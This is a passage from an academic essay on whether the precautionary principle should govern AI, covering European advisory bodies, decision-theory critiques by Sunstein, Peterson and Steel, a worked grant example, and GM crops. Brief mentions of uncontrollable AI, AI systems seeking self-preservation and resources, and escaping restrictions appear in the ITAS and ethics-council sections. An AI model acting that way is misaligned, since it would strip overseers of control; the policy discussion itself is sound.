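On 16 February 2017, long before the current models existed, the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a law on robots. The law was mainly meant to settle who pays when a robot causes damage. A voluntary code for robotics engineers, annexed to the resolution, includes the precautionary principle, under which researchers should anticipate the effects of their work on safety and take precautions in proportion to the level of protection, while encouraging progress. Under a companion set of rules, designers should include kill switches.

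Mady Delvaux, the member from Luxembourg who prepared the resolution, warned in a May 2016 draft that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and endanger humanity's control over its creation, and perhaps its survival. The Parliament endorsed precaution for robots but dropped the warning of disaster, keeping only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term. Its members seem to have had care robots, drones and driverless cars in mind, and for those a duty to anticipate accidents is close to ordinary product safety.

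A year later STOA, the Parliament's technology assessment panel, published *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), a collection of four essays. The computer scientist Peter Bentley dismissed runaway AI as a myth, arguing that every advance in intelligence takes extensive design and testing. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the risk of catastrophe deserved serious study, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, was optimistic provided people dealt with the risks. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wanted the EU to ban research that aims at artificial consciousness or risks creating it, because conscious machines might suffer.

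Metzinger's proposal is precautionary in form, since nobody knows whether a machine can suffer, and it is stricter than anything in the Code. But it protects machines, so it gives no direct reason to act on discrimination or loss of human control. The table omits the collection because its four writers disagree too much to share a position. The collection contains good arguments both for and against precaution against an AI catastrophe, so it does not show which side the Parliament's own technology assessors favoured.

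### Technology assessors in Vienna and Karlsruhe

The Austrian Parliament briefing comes from a service that scans new technologies for members of parliament. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' technology assessment institute and the Austrian Institute of Technology, a research company, prepared it in May 2018 and updated it in November 2022. It begins with AI programs beating champions at Go and poker, then explains that deep learning systems form their own models of the world from huge amounts of data, which makes their development hard to predict. Within a few years, according to the briefing, such systems might learn so much and so fast that individual and political control over them would appear impossible. The political question is how to steer a technology when nobody can predict what it will be able to do.

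The briefing's argument is very close to the reasoning behind precaution. The stakes are high, the science cannot predict the outcome, and politicians have to make decisions anyway. But it never mentions precaution, either as *Vorsorge* or as the precautionary principle, and it ends without a recommendation. The writers may have seen their job as raising the question and leaving the answer to parliament.

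The briefing would do little to help an authority meet the *Pfizer* ruling's requirement of scientific support for a risk. It cites one scholarly article and moves rather quickly from games to a loss of political control, a step that Bareis, Ackerl and Heil criticise in the academic literature. Despite its title, it never explains how humanity might end. It also mentions no documented harms, but this is weaker evidence of neglect because each paper in its series covers one topic.

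The project in Karlsruhe was far more thorough. ITAS, the institute that also runs the Bundestag's technology assessment office, carried out "Systemic and Existential Risks of AI" in 2024 and 2025, funded by Germany's research ministry. One half dealt with systemic risks and the other with uncontrollable AI. For the second half, the researchers planned to review the literature, conduct a Delphi survey, and then interview specialists about Germany. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing those of others. The literature review is the one by Bareis and colleagues.

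ITAS justified the project by arguing that researchers have established ways to assess AI's direct effects on individuals and companies, but no consistent approach to systemic or existential risks. It said that considering these risks early is essential for public acceptance of the technology, and therefore for its economic success. This practical argument is easier to make to a ministry that wants more German AI, but it is a weaker reason for early attention than the precautionary principle, which gives possible victims a claim to protection whether or not the product succeeds commercially.

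In a later call for proposals, *Existential risk of AI*, which closed in March 2025, ITAS offered up to €70,000 for an expert report on the technical conditions for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. It called the scenarios speculative and wanted the report to focus on what would have to be true for them to occur and how much of that was already true. It told applicants to distinguish carefully between "verified knowledge, well-founded assumptions and conjecture".

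ITAS asked whether almost any AI system with a goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, and whether this claim is an assumption, a conclusion or something else. It also asked whether it makes sense to test dangerous abilities one at a time, since the danger might come from several working together. ITAS did not present this as an application of the precautionary principle, but the European Commission's guidelines require a scientific evaluation of this kind before an authority may invoke the principle, and the EU courts likewise do not accept conjecture as a basis for invoking it. ITAS did the preparatory work for a precautionary decision and left the decision to others.

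Their professional habits also make them reluctant to go further. In a 2024 interview, Reinhard Heil, who led the project on uncontrollable AI, discussed with von Wendt whether Germany takes the danger seriously. Heil replied that the German Ethics Council and many technology assessors had studied AI's risks intensively, but conceded that uncontrollable AI had received less attention. He said technology assessors avoid concrete statements about the more distant future. This habit is sound for scholars who do not want to be wrong, but it becomes a problem if a slow-moving parliament needs advice before the evidence is in.

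Karl von Wendt, a novelist with a doctorate on AI, took the opposite view. He wanted developers to give up general-purpose AI, at least until people understand how to control it, and to build specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He claimed, without giving evidence, that specialised systems could solve almost all scientific and social problems. If he was right, society would lose little by waiting, which would meet one of Gardiner's conditions for choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Von Wendt did not use the word *Vorsorge* either, though his position is stricter than that of any public body in the table.

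### Dignity, rights and human agency

Ethics councils more often start from what people are owed. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the Commission, set out nine principles for AI in March 2018 and put human dignity first and autonomy second. The Rathenau Institute, the Dutch technology assessment body, argued from human rights in a 2017 report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. The report proposed two new rights: a right not to be measured, analysed or coached, and a right to meaningful contact with another person. France's pilot committee on digital ethics, in its 2023 opinion on generative AI, was concerned with truth, manipulation and the habit of treating chatbots as people.

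In *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), the German Ethics Council asked whether handing a task to a machine expands or reduces people's authorship of their own actions. It applied this test to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration.

None of these concerns depends on scientific uncertainty. A right to human contact, for example, would still apply if care robots were proven harmless. These arguments can therefore support action on documented harms without relying on the precautionary principle.

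In September 2026, the EGE called for a "systemic and anticipatory approach" to combining AI with data from people's brains, according to era.gv.at's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026). Anticipation overlaps with the everyday sense of *Vorsorge*, but it does not specify how much evidence an authority needs.

Two months later the EGE and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published their joint statement on the next phase of AI. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from DG Humana, an institute on technology and human dignity, reports that the Commission called this an unusual step. The advisers argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. They want the EU to keep its existing laws strong, adjust the pace of development to the danger, build up its own capacity to test models, and learn from failures and near misses.

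The advisers say that lower-risk uses of AI may move faster, while high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse ones need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. Like the judges in *Pfizer*, they give weight to whether damage can be undone. They also treat safety and security as absolute prerequisites for developing AI. Taken literally, this is stricter than the Commission's version of precaution, under which doing nothing can be a legitimate response. But in their abstract they also call for a "proportionate, risk-based approach", and an authority cannot treat a requirement as absolute while adjusting it in proportion to risk. A minister who read only the abstract could use it to defend either a strict policy or a fairly relaxed one.

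Only part of this advice rests on precaution, because some of it would still apply if research showed that the systems were safe. Suppose scientists showed that a highly autonomous system in a benefits office never made a factual mistake and could not escape its restrictions. There would be little reason left for the extra safety tests, but the demand for human oversight might survive, because the advisers also want to protect human agency and democratic accountability. A parent could still object that no official can explain a decision or change it.

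Human agency could connect the two cases. In the Dutch scandal, neither officials nor parents could see why the model had picked out a family, and in an irreversible loss of control, nobody could correct the system. An ethics council might say that both are wrong because people have lost the power to understand and change decisions that govern their lives. This reason applies to both even though the discrimination is certain and the catastrophe is not. But a council that relied on agency alone would still need a rule for how strong the signs of a coming loss of control must be before a government restricts a model.

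## The objection that precaution cannot rank risks

The fourth premise is that a norm covering both kinds of harm guides advisory bodies on what to do about both. Authorities have limited money and staff, so they have to choose which of the qualifying threats to act on. Critics say the precautionary principle cannot help them choose because it offers no way to compare threats. Some go further and say the principle contradicts itself.

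### Paralysis

Sunstein made the best-known version of this criticism in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He criticises a strong principle under which governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. But regulation has risks of its own. If regulators keep a new drug off the market until they have removed every doubt, patients may die whom the drug would have saved. If they close nuclear power stations, electricity companies may burn more coal, and the smoke kills people. The strong principle forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. Because it forbids every option, including doing nothing, it paralyses anyone who takes it literally.

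A tax office that gives up its fraud-scoring model would be in the same position, because it must still choose which files to check. Officials who choose by instinct may also discriminate, and nobody can rerun their instincts on old files to count the errors. If the strong principle covered discrimination, it would forbid both methods.

Sunstein also explains why people find the principle helpful anyway. They notice some risks and overlook others, so the principle seems to point in one direction. They give more weight to dangers that come easily to mind, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains they never had. Many also trust nature, so someone who worries about synthetic pesticides may never think about the poisons that plants make. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) grants that interfering with natural processes can be hazardous, but still holds that the strongest forms of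 the principle are incoherent.

The objection works against the principle Sunstein describes, but few public bodies hold that principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replies that the argument tacitly assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most versions require a serious threat, and the European Commission's also requires authorities to compare the costs and benefits of both courses. The risks are also often unequal. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that many had led to no regulation, or only to mild measures such as a warning label on products containing saccharin.

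But part of the objection survives, because a regulator who removes one danger must still compare it with any danger that the removal creates, to make sure the new one isn't greater. Weak versions of the principle avoid paralysis by requiring so little that, according to *The Paralyzing Principle* (*Regulation*, 2002), no reasonable person could object to them, but they don't explain how to make this comparison.

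### Peterson's proof

Martin Peterson's 2006 proof that the principle is incoherent as a decision rule does not rely on an exaggerated version. Peterson divides outcomes into fatal ones, which are so bad that the principle is supposed to guard against them, and all the rest. He assumes that decision-makers can judge which outcomes are more likely, though not that they have numerical probabilities. His more powerful theorem combines four conditions:

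1. **Precaution:** if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, the decision-maker should prefer the safer option. The condition ignores negligible chances.
2. **Trade-offs:** a better chance of a good ordinary outcome, in place of a worse ordinary outcome, can exactly make up for some non-negligible rise in the chance of a fatal one.
3. **Dominance:** if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the decision-maker should not prefer the other.
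4. **Ordering:** the decision-maker can rank all the options, and the ranking is transitive. If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

Peterson proved that no decision-maker can satisfy all four. He blamed precaution, because he thought the other three were reasonable.

The conflict can arise, for example, when a regulator compares three designs for a medicine factory. A fatal accident would be equally bad in each, and the larger designs are more likely to produce enough medicine for everyone.

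| Design | Fatal accident | Too little medicine | Enough medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0% | 60% | 39.0% |
| Medium | 1.6% | 40% | 58.4% |
| Large | 2.2% | 20% | 77.8% |

Suppose that "sufficiently more likely" means at least one percentage point more likely. The medium factory is only 0.6 points more likely than the small one to have a fatal accident, so the precaution condition does not apply. The trade-off condition implies that the regulator should accept some exchanges of this kind. Suppose it accepts this one, and so considers the medium factory at least as good as the small one. For the same reason, it considers the large factory at least as good as the medium one. By transitivity, the large factory must be at least as good as the small one. But the large factory is 1.2 points more likely than the small one to have a fatal accident, so the precaution condition implies that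 the small one is better, which contradicts this ranking.

The example follows Stefánsson's explanation, in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018), that steps too small to matter individually can add up to one that does matter. Stefánsson also strengthened the proof by showing that the contradiction arises even without the dominance condition, and even if the benefit only has to be enough to make up for the extra risk, rather than balance it exactly. This answers Steel's objection that someone with only rough categories, such as "good" and "catastrophic", cannot say what would balance exactly.

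An obvious repair is to look at the total risk instead of the difference and accept any option below a fixed limit, but Stefánsson shows that this causes a different problem. Suppose a ministry will tolerate a 1% chance of an environmental disaster, and 20 farm chemicals each carry an independent chance of 0.1%. Each chemical passes alone, but together they create a risk of about 2%. To avoid breaking its own rule, the ministry would have to consider together every chemical it will ever be asked to approve. An authority that judged AI models one by one would have the same difficulty.

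### Boyer-Kassem's reply

Thomas Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, accepts Peterson's logic but attacks his premises.

The proof assumes that the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes. Boyer-Kassem replies that precaution may matter most when nobody can do this, as with the unforeseen damage to the ozone layer. This limits where the proof applies, but it doesn't help an authority that has to set priorities. Stefánsson points out that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise decision rule of any kind for such situations.

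Boyer-Kassem also thinks Peterson's condition misstates precaution, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, the managers of a leaking nuclear plant do not know what kind of leak they have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repair Y would kill the repair team in one kind of leak, which has a probability of 20%, while repair X would kill the team in five other kinds, each with a probability of about 10%. Peterson's condition favors X because 10% is less than 20%. No sensible advocate of precaution would choose X, because it would kill the team about half the time.

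That is a flaw in the wording, but the objection to the principle still stands. Stefánsson suggests limiting the condition to choices in which each option has only one possible fatal outcome. Any full version of precaution should get such simple cases right, including the factory example.

Boyer-Kassem's best objection is still the one to the trade-off condition, because anyone who refuses to trade ordinary benefits against mass death will reject that condition. Peterson (2017) replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that he could answer every objection, but Boyer-Kassem (2017) stood by all of them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*.

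A newer result clarifies what they disagree about. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Rush Stewart (2025; not the lawyer Richard Stewart) drops the assumptions that decision-makers can rank all their options and compare all probabilities. The contradiction remains if, for even one pair of options, the decision-maker would accept the one with a sufficiently higher risk of catastrophe. This is almost obvious, because a rule that never permits a substantial increase in catastrophic risk must conflict with permitting one once.

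Peterson has therefore shown only that precaution conflicts with trade-offs that most people accept, not that it contradicts itself. Stefánsson's example is AI research, which most people who know about its catastrophic risks still support because they expect safer roads and more accurate diagnoses. An advisory body that agrees with them cannot also treat precaution as a strict rule for choosing between policies. It could still use the principle to decide how much evidence is enough, which Peterson allows.

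### One grant, two projects

Suppose a ministry has the budget to fund only one of two AI projects for a year. Project A checks the models that benefits offices use and prevents 9,000 wrongful decisions a year. Project B improves the safeguards on highly capable models and halves the yearly probability, p, of an accident that would kill one million people. Experts agree only that p is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100.

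Without either project, the expected number of deaths each year is p times one million. Project B halves that number, so it averts 0.5 expected deaths a year if p is at the bottom of the range and 5,000 if p is at the top.

A weak precautionary principle covers both projects, if the ministry extends it to people's rights. The ministry cannot then reject B because p is uncertain, or A because nobody knows exactly which families the models will harm. But the principle does not rank the projects, so the ministry could comply by funding either.

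The accident is by far the worst possible outcome, and maximin favours B if the ministry applies it to the unknown value of p. The worst possible value is 1 in 100. At that value, the ministry should expect 10,000 deaths if it funds A, and 5,000 deaths plus 9,000 wrongful decisions if it funds B. Unless the ministry considers the wrongful decisions worse than 5,000 deaths, maximin requires it to fund B, even if the true value of p is one in a million.

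Standard maximin, however, compares final outcomes and ignores probabilities, so it gives the opposite answer. Project B makes the accident less likely but not impossible. The worst outcome with A is a million deaths, and the worst outcome with B is a million deaths and 9,000 wrongful decisions. Standard maximin therefore selects A, whatever p is. It would select B only if B ruled out the accident. Gardiner's conditions do not justify using maximin here, because neither project guarantees an acceptable minimum.

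To compare expected values, the ministry needs to know p and must also decide how many wrongful decisions are as bad as one death.

| Wrongful decisions as bad as one death | Value of A, in deaths averted | B is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | about 1 in 560 |
| 100 | 90 | about 1 in 5,600 |
| 1,000 | 9 | about 1 in 56,000 |

All three break-even points lie within the experts' range, so the ministry cannot choose without narrowing that range. The rate of exchange is also hard to defend, because a wrongful decision might delay a payment by a week or, as in the Netherlands, contribute to a family losing its home. Many rights lawyers would object to setting any rate.

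The ministry might try to avoid the problem by giving every value of p the same weight, which makes the average about 1 in 200, so B averts about 2,500 expected deaths. But it could just as reasonably give the same weight to each tenfold step in the range, so that p is as likely to lie between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The average is then about 1 in 920, and B averts about 540 expected deaths. If ten wrongful decisions are as bad as one death, A is worth 900 averted deaths, so the ministry would fund B under the first weighting and A under the second. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating real uncertainty as if it were a casino game with known odds.

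### Steel's proportionality

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, tries to make precaution usable without turning it into a calculation of expected value. He builds each version of the principle from a level of harm, a level of evidence and a recommended measure. He also requires each version to be proportional, meaning that it passes two tests. Under the consistency test, a version that recommends a measure must not also recommend against it. Under the efficiency test, the authority should choose the least costly of the measures that the version consistently recommends.

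The consistency test is a good answer to Sunstein. Suppose a version of the precautionary principle requires action against climate catastrophe, and the proposed measure is a carbon tax. The tax would be self-defeating if it also caused a catastrophe. Steel argues that it would not, because its estimated cost is 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, according to Neil Manson's review, *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The same version therefore does not forbid the tax.

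The result for the grant depends on the level of harm the ministry chooses. If it chooses mass death, the principle recommends B, and B passes the consistency test because wrongful benefit decisions fall below that level and so don't count against it. If the ministry chooses any serious violation of people's rights, the principle recommends both projects. Since the ministry can afford only one, each recommendation counts against the other, and this version of the principle arguably fails the test.

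The efficiency test does not determine whether the ministry should choose A or B. Under the test, the ministry should prefer a cheaper project that also halved p, but A and B cost the same and protect different people from different harms.

In a related complaint about the book, Manson writes that Steel gives clear examples of what is and is not catastrophic, but does not explain what makes something a health or economic catastrophe, or how to compare the two. Comparing the harms in the grant decision is harder still, because one of them is a violation of rights. Steel's tests can show that a version of the principle is usable, but which project gets the money depends on the version chosen.

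### Putting catastrophe first

Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, use a lexicographic rule to address the division of resources. Under this rule, an authority first chooses whatever makes catastrophe least likely, and considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break a tie.

If the accident is the only catastrophe in question, the rule selects B whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million and A would prevent nine million wrongful decisions instead of 9,000. Steel and Bartha say their model can nevertheless recommend balanced spending on catastrophes and other concerns. One reason might be that the rule concerns catastrophe in the long run, and a state that neglects everything else may lose the money and public support it needs to prevent later disasters. This reasoning could justify A if wrongful decisions seriously weakened the state,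 but not simply because they wrong the families.

Another way to help the families is to count the injustice itself as a catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem and Duchene (2023) extend the lexicographic model to "ethical catastrophes". They discuss the exclusion of men who have sex with men from blood donation, a precaution against HIV that may be discriminatory.

Suppose the ministry counts 9,000 wrongful decisions as one catastrophe, equal in rank to the accident, and tries to minimise the expected number of catastrophes. Project A prevents one for certain. Project B prevents at most 0.005 in expectation, because it lowers the probability of the accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The rule now selects A for every value of p, although the facts are the same. If the ministry ranked the accident higher, the rule would select B again.

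The threshold for catastrophe also causes problems when the harms are all of one kind. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during a pandemic. Suppose it counts 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe, and its health advisers all predict at most 9,999 without a lockdown. A large enough economic gain could then justify keeping the country open. But if one unreliable expert predicts 10,000, no economic gain could justify it, because the expert might be right, even though one extra patient should not make so much difference.

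If the government makes the border vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, its preferences can become circular. In a series of policies, each with one more patient and a larger economic gain than the one before, the government should prefer each policy to the previous one. But it should also prefer the first to the last, because the last is clearly catastrophic. If it instead refuses to choose whenever the border is unclear, it is paralysed again.

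Steel and Bartha can reply that the rule is only a model, and that a good approximation may lead to better decisions than precise probabilities that nobody has. Stefánsson accepts that this may be true in some very important cases. The reply is convincing when an authority is choosing between ways of preventing the same disaster, but much less convincing for the grant, where the rule gives no weight to the families unless there is a tie.

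### Reversibility and information

A more modest approach is to give extra weight to harm that people cannot undo and to measures they can learn from. Sunstein's advice to pay to keep options open draws on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that doing so makes sense when the outcomes are uncertain, research may reduce the uncertainty, and one of the choices is irreversible. For example, because cutting down a rainforest cannot be undone, a government may do better to leave it standing until scientists have studied it and then decide.

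Reversibility favours giving the grant to B, because the state can repay money it has wrongly withheld but cannot bring back a million people. Repayment would still not restore a broken family or a childhood spent in debt. Reversibility also does not account for how likely the accident is, so a ministry that treated it as decisive would have to fund B even if the chance of the accident were one in a million. It works better as one consideration among several, or as a tiebreaker between projects that are otherwise about equal.

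The value of information is more useful because it suggests a third option, studying p. Suppose 100 wrongful decisions are as bad as one death, so that A is worth 90 deaths averted. The ministry's advisers think there is one chance in 100 that p is at the top of the range, and that otherwise it is at the bottom. B then averts about 50 deaths on average, so the ministry should fund A. But if a reliable study showed that p was high, the ministry could switch to B and avert 5,000 deaths instead of the equivalent of 90. Since there is one chance in 100 of this, the study's expected gain is about 49 deaths averted for each year in which the ministry acts on the result, which is more than half the value of Project A.

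This calculation also uses a made-up probability, and no real study could measure p directly. Researchers could test whether the existing safeguards fail under pressure, which might rule out part of the range. The ministry would not need exact numbers to see that a study is worth most if its result could change the decision. If every plausible result would lead it to fund A, it should do so without paying for the study.

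None of these repairs gives the ministry a ranking without a further judgement about what counts as catastrophic, how bad a wrongful decision is, or how likely the accident is. Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that precaution can set priorities. It is true in the weaker sense that precaution can justify putting both projects on the list and researching B. Many good norms have the same limit. For example, a court's duty to give everyone a fair hearing does not determine which case it should hear first. Some measures also don't compete for the same money, since a law can require developers to pay for safety tests and benefits offices to pay for checks on discrimination.

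### Competition for attention

Attention, like money, is limited. Nordmann worried that speculation uses up ethical attention. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, has charged that talk of existential risk benefits the AI industry. The usual reasoning is that when a company warns that its product could end the world, it also advertises how powerful the product is.

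The claim about industry's interests is a good reason to examine a company's warnings carefully, but not to reject them. A company can also profit from the opposite message, because persuading regulators that catastrophe is a fantasy may help it avoid expensive tests. Whether the warnings distract people from present harms matters more.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Overall,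 participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that each new worry pushes out an old one. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have to divide limited money and hearing time between risks. Voters could become more worried about both risks while their government funded only Project B. The experiments also measured what people said after reading a few headlines, not the effects of years of news coverage.

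Evidence about institutions would have to come from their agendas and budgets. The omission of bias and privacy from the 2026 International AI Safety Report looks like displacement, but the topics may have moved to other assessments. By contrast, the AI Act's scientific panel plans to study socio-technical risks alongside catastrophic ones. Neither example is conclusive. A researcher could compare how many hearings, staff and grants went to discrimination before and after catastrophic risk became prominent, though it would be hard to know what would have happened otherwise.

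*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument as a series of premises so that readers can assess each one. Uuk's work for the Future of Life Institute gives him an interest in the outcome, but the method is useful whoever applies it. The argument concludes that public bodies should talk less about catastrophe. For this it needs the factual premise that attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harms, and the further premise that the lost attention would have done more good. If a council spent less time on discrimination but prevented a disaster, the distraction might have been worth it.

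The second of these premises is a ranking of risks, so people who make the distraction argument face the same problem as the ministry. They have to argue that present harms deserve priority, just as their opponents have to argue for putting the largest possible disaster first. An ethics council with time for one major opinion on AI next year should explain why its chosen topic matters more than the alternative. Appealing to precaution would not be enough, because it could support either topic.

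## The objection that precaution becomes opposition to technology

Other critics care less about how the precautionary principle ranks risks than about what it does to inventions. They think officials invoke it to gain time and end up stopping the technology. Their argument has four premises:

1. Scientists never finish studying a new technology, so some uncertainty always remains.
2. Nobody can prove that a product will never do harm, so a developer who bears the burden of proof cannot meet it.
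3. A restriction that officials impose until they know more therefore has no natural end, and a temporary measure becomes a permanent ban.
4. The people who would have benefited never find out what they missed, so few of them ask officials to lift the ban.

The critics conclude that precaution works as opposition to technology, whatever its supporters intend.

The fourth premise describes a real asymmetry. If a new drug kills a patient, the family can sue the company and blame the regulator, but if a patient dies while a drug is waiting for approval, the family has probably never heard of the drug. The second premise is weaker because it assumes the developer must prove complete safety. The EU courts reject zero risk as a standard, and most versions of the principle do not require it.

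### The charge applied to AI

The fullest statement of this objection for AI is *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Under their strict definition of the principle, anyone who proposes a technology that may do harm must prove that it will not, and governments should limit its use until then. They list 11 policies they consider precautionary. Some would ban a use of AI, such as police facial recognition. Others would require advance permission or impose conditions such as human review of significant decisions.

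Castro and McLaughlin give good examples of the hidden harms of precaution. New York made companies that tested driverless cars pay for police supervision, and very little testing took place there. Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital trained a system called Deep Patient on the health data of 700,000 people. It predicted schizophrenia extremely well, which doctors struggle to do, but its developers could not easily tell why it made a particular prediction. A rule that allowed only explainable AI might stop doctors from using such a system.

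But several of the 11 policies have little to do with precaution. A taxi industry group wanted New York to ban driverless cars for 50 years because it feared for drivers' jobs, so better safety data would not have changed its position.

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known version of this objection in European policy. His report on Europe's competitiveness, which the European Commission released on 9 September 2024, counts around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. In a passage reproduced in Collison's *Draghi on Europe*, Draghi complains that many EU laws "take a precautionary approach" by dictating business practices in advance. His example is the AI Act's extra requirements for models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Later that month, ITIF's *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report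 Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) used the report to argue for more flexible AI rules.

Draghi calls a rule precautionary if it applies before any harm occurs. By that definition a speed limit is precautionary, even though the danger of speeding is well established. The figures also count laws and regulators without measuring how much they reduce growth. In the same passage, Draghi blames fragmented national procedures for discouraging inventors from registering their rights. A company with that problem might prefer one strict European rule to 27 different national ones.

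### The innovation principle

Critics of precaution offer an "innovation principle" as a counterweight. ITIF bases its version on the claim that the overwhelming majority of innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks. It concludes that governments should encourage innovation and regulate only where markets, the courts and existing laws are unlikely to prevent harm that is more than minor.

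The European version came from industry. The European Risk Forum, a Brussels think tank whose members included chemical and tobacco companies, promoted it. In October 2013 the heads of a dozen companies, including BASF and Bayer, asked the presidents of the EU institutions to adopt it. They wanted officials to assess how any proposed rule would affect innovation. The Commission built the idea into its procedures in 2018, but the EU treaties contain no such principle.

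The European version of the innovation principle adds little, because the Commission's guidelines on precaution already tell officials to weigh the drawbacks of acting, which would include lost inventions. ITIF's version goes further by requiring regulators to show that a rule is needed. That is a sensible default for delivery robots. However, knowing that most innovations are fairly safe does not help identify the dangerous ones, and people usually invoke precaution because they think they have found one.

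### Genetically modified crops

Europe's treatment of genetically modified (GM) crops fits the critics' argument better than any other case. A company that wants to sell GM seed, such as maize with a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to caterpillars, must apply for approval. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks to health and the environment. The Commission then drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it. If they don't reach a qualified majority for or against the draft, the Commission decides. An approval lasts up to ten years, and the company can apply to renew it.

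In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals of GM crops until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved none until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

Approvals for planting hardly resumed even after the stricter rules were in place. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell an insect-resistant maize called 1507. Twelve years later, the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. EU farmers grow only one GM crop, a maize that the EU approved in 1998, and most of it is grown in Spain. European livestock nevertheless eat large amounts of GM soya from the Americas, because the EU has approved many GM crops for import.

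Later research has mostly been reassuring. In 2010 the Commission summarised 130 EU-funded research projects and concluded that GM organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, found no substantiated evidence that food from the GM crops on sale was less safe than other food. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, though herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers. The economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and estimated that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average.

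A 2013 report from the European Environment Agency, the EU's environmental information body, dissented. It warned that weak risk assessment could make GM crops "a late lessons case in the making", meaning one in which governments ignore early warnings (passage reproduced by the Nature Institute). ITIF goes too far when it calls GM organisms "perfectly safe", because the National Academies judged only the crops already on sale.

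Reassuring research should be able to end a precautionary restriction, but in most of Europe it did not end the restrictions on GM crops. In 2015 the EU instead let national governments ban the planting of these crops for reasons unrelated to safety, such as land use or economic effects, and 17 countries used this power within the year. A defender of precaution can fairly say that these bans no longer rest on the principle. The Court of Justice also rejected Italy's precautionary defence of its earlier ban in the Fidenato case. But critics can answer that precaution gave opponents of GM crops time to find other reasons to ban them.

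The critics are right about procedures that require a political vote. A product can wait indefinitely because no government has to say what evidence would change its vote. Under the AI Act, however, a developer does not need permission from the AI Office or the member states to release a general-purpose model, so hostile governments could not keep it off the market merely by failing to agree.

### How many alarms were false?

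If precaution regularly turned into bans on harmless things, there should be many examples. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, another chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as excessive regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if an authority had regulated a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met this definition.

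| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | GM organisms |
| No authority regulated it | 11 | The supposed link between a measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk had to be traded against another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

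US authorities made all four mistaken decisions, and two of them were not restrictions. In 1971 the agriculture department planned for extra maize because it expected a crop disease to destroy much of the harvest again. In 1976 precaution led the government to use a technology too quickly, when President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Officials stopped after about 40 million vaccinations, when a rare nerve disease proved more common among vaccinated people.

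Food irradiation is the best example for this objection. The US Food and Drug Administration approved no new uses of it from the late 1960s until the early 1980s, although the method is safe for consumers and kills germs that cause food poisoning.

The 88 cases are accusations that critics happened to publish, not a sample of precautionary measures, so four out of 88 is not an error rate for precaution. The cases also cannot include machines that nobody built for fear of regulation, the kind of loss that worries the critics most. The result depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. If authorities had regulated all of them and every one proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms.

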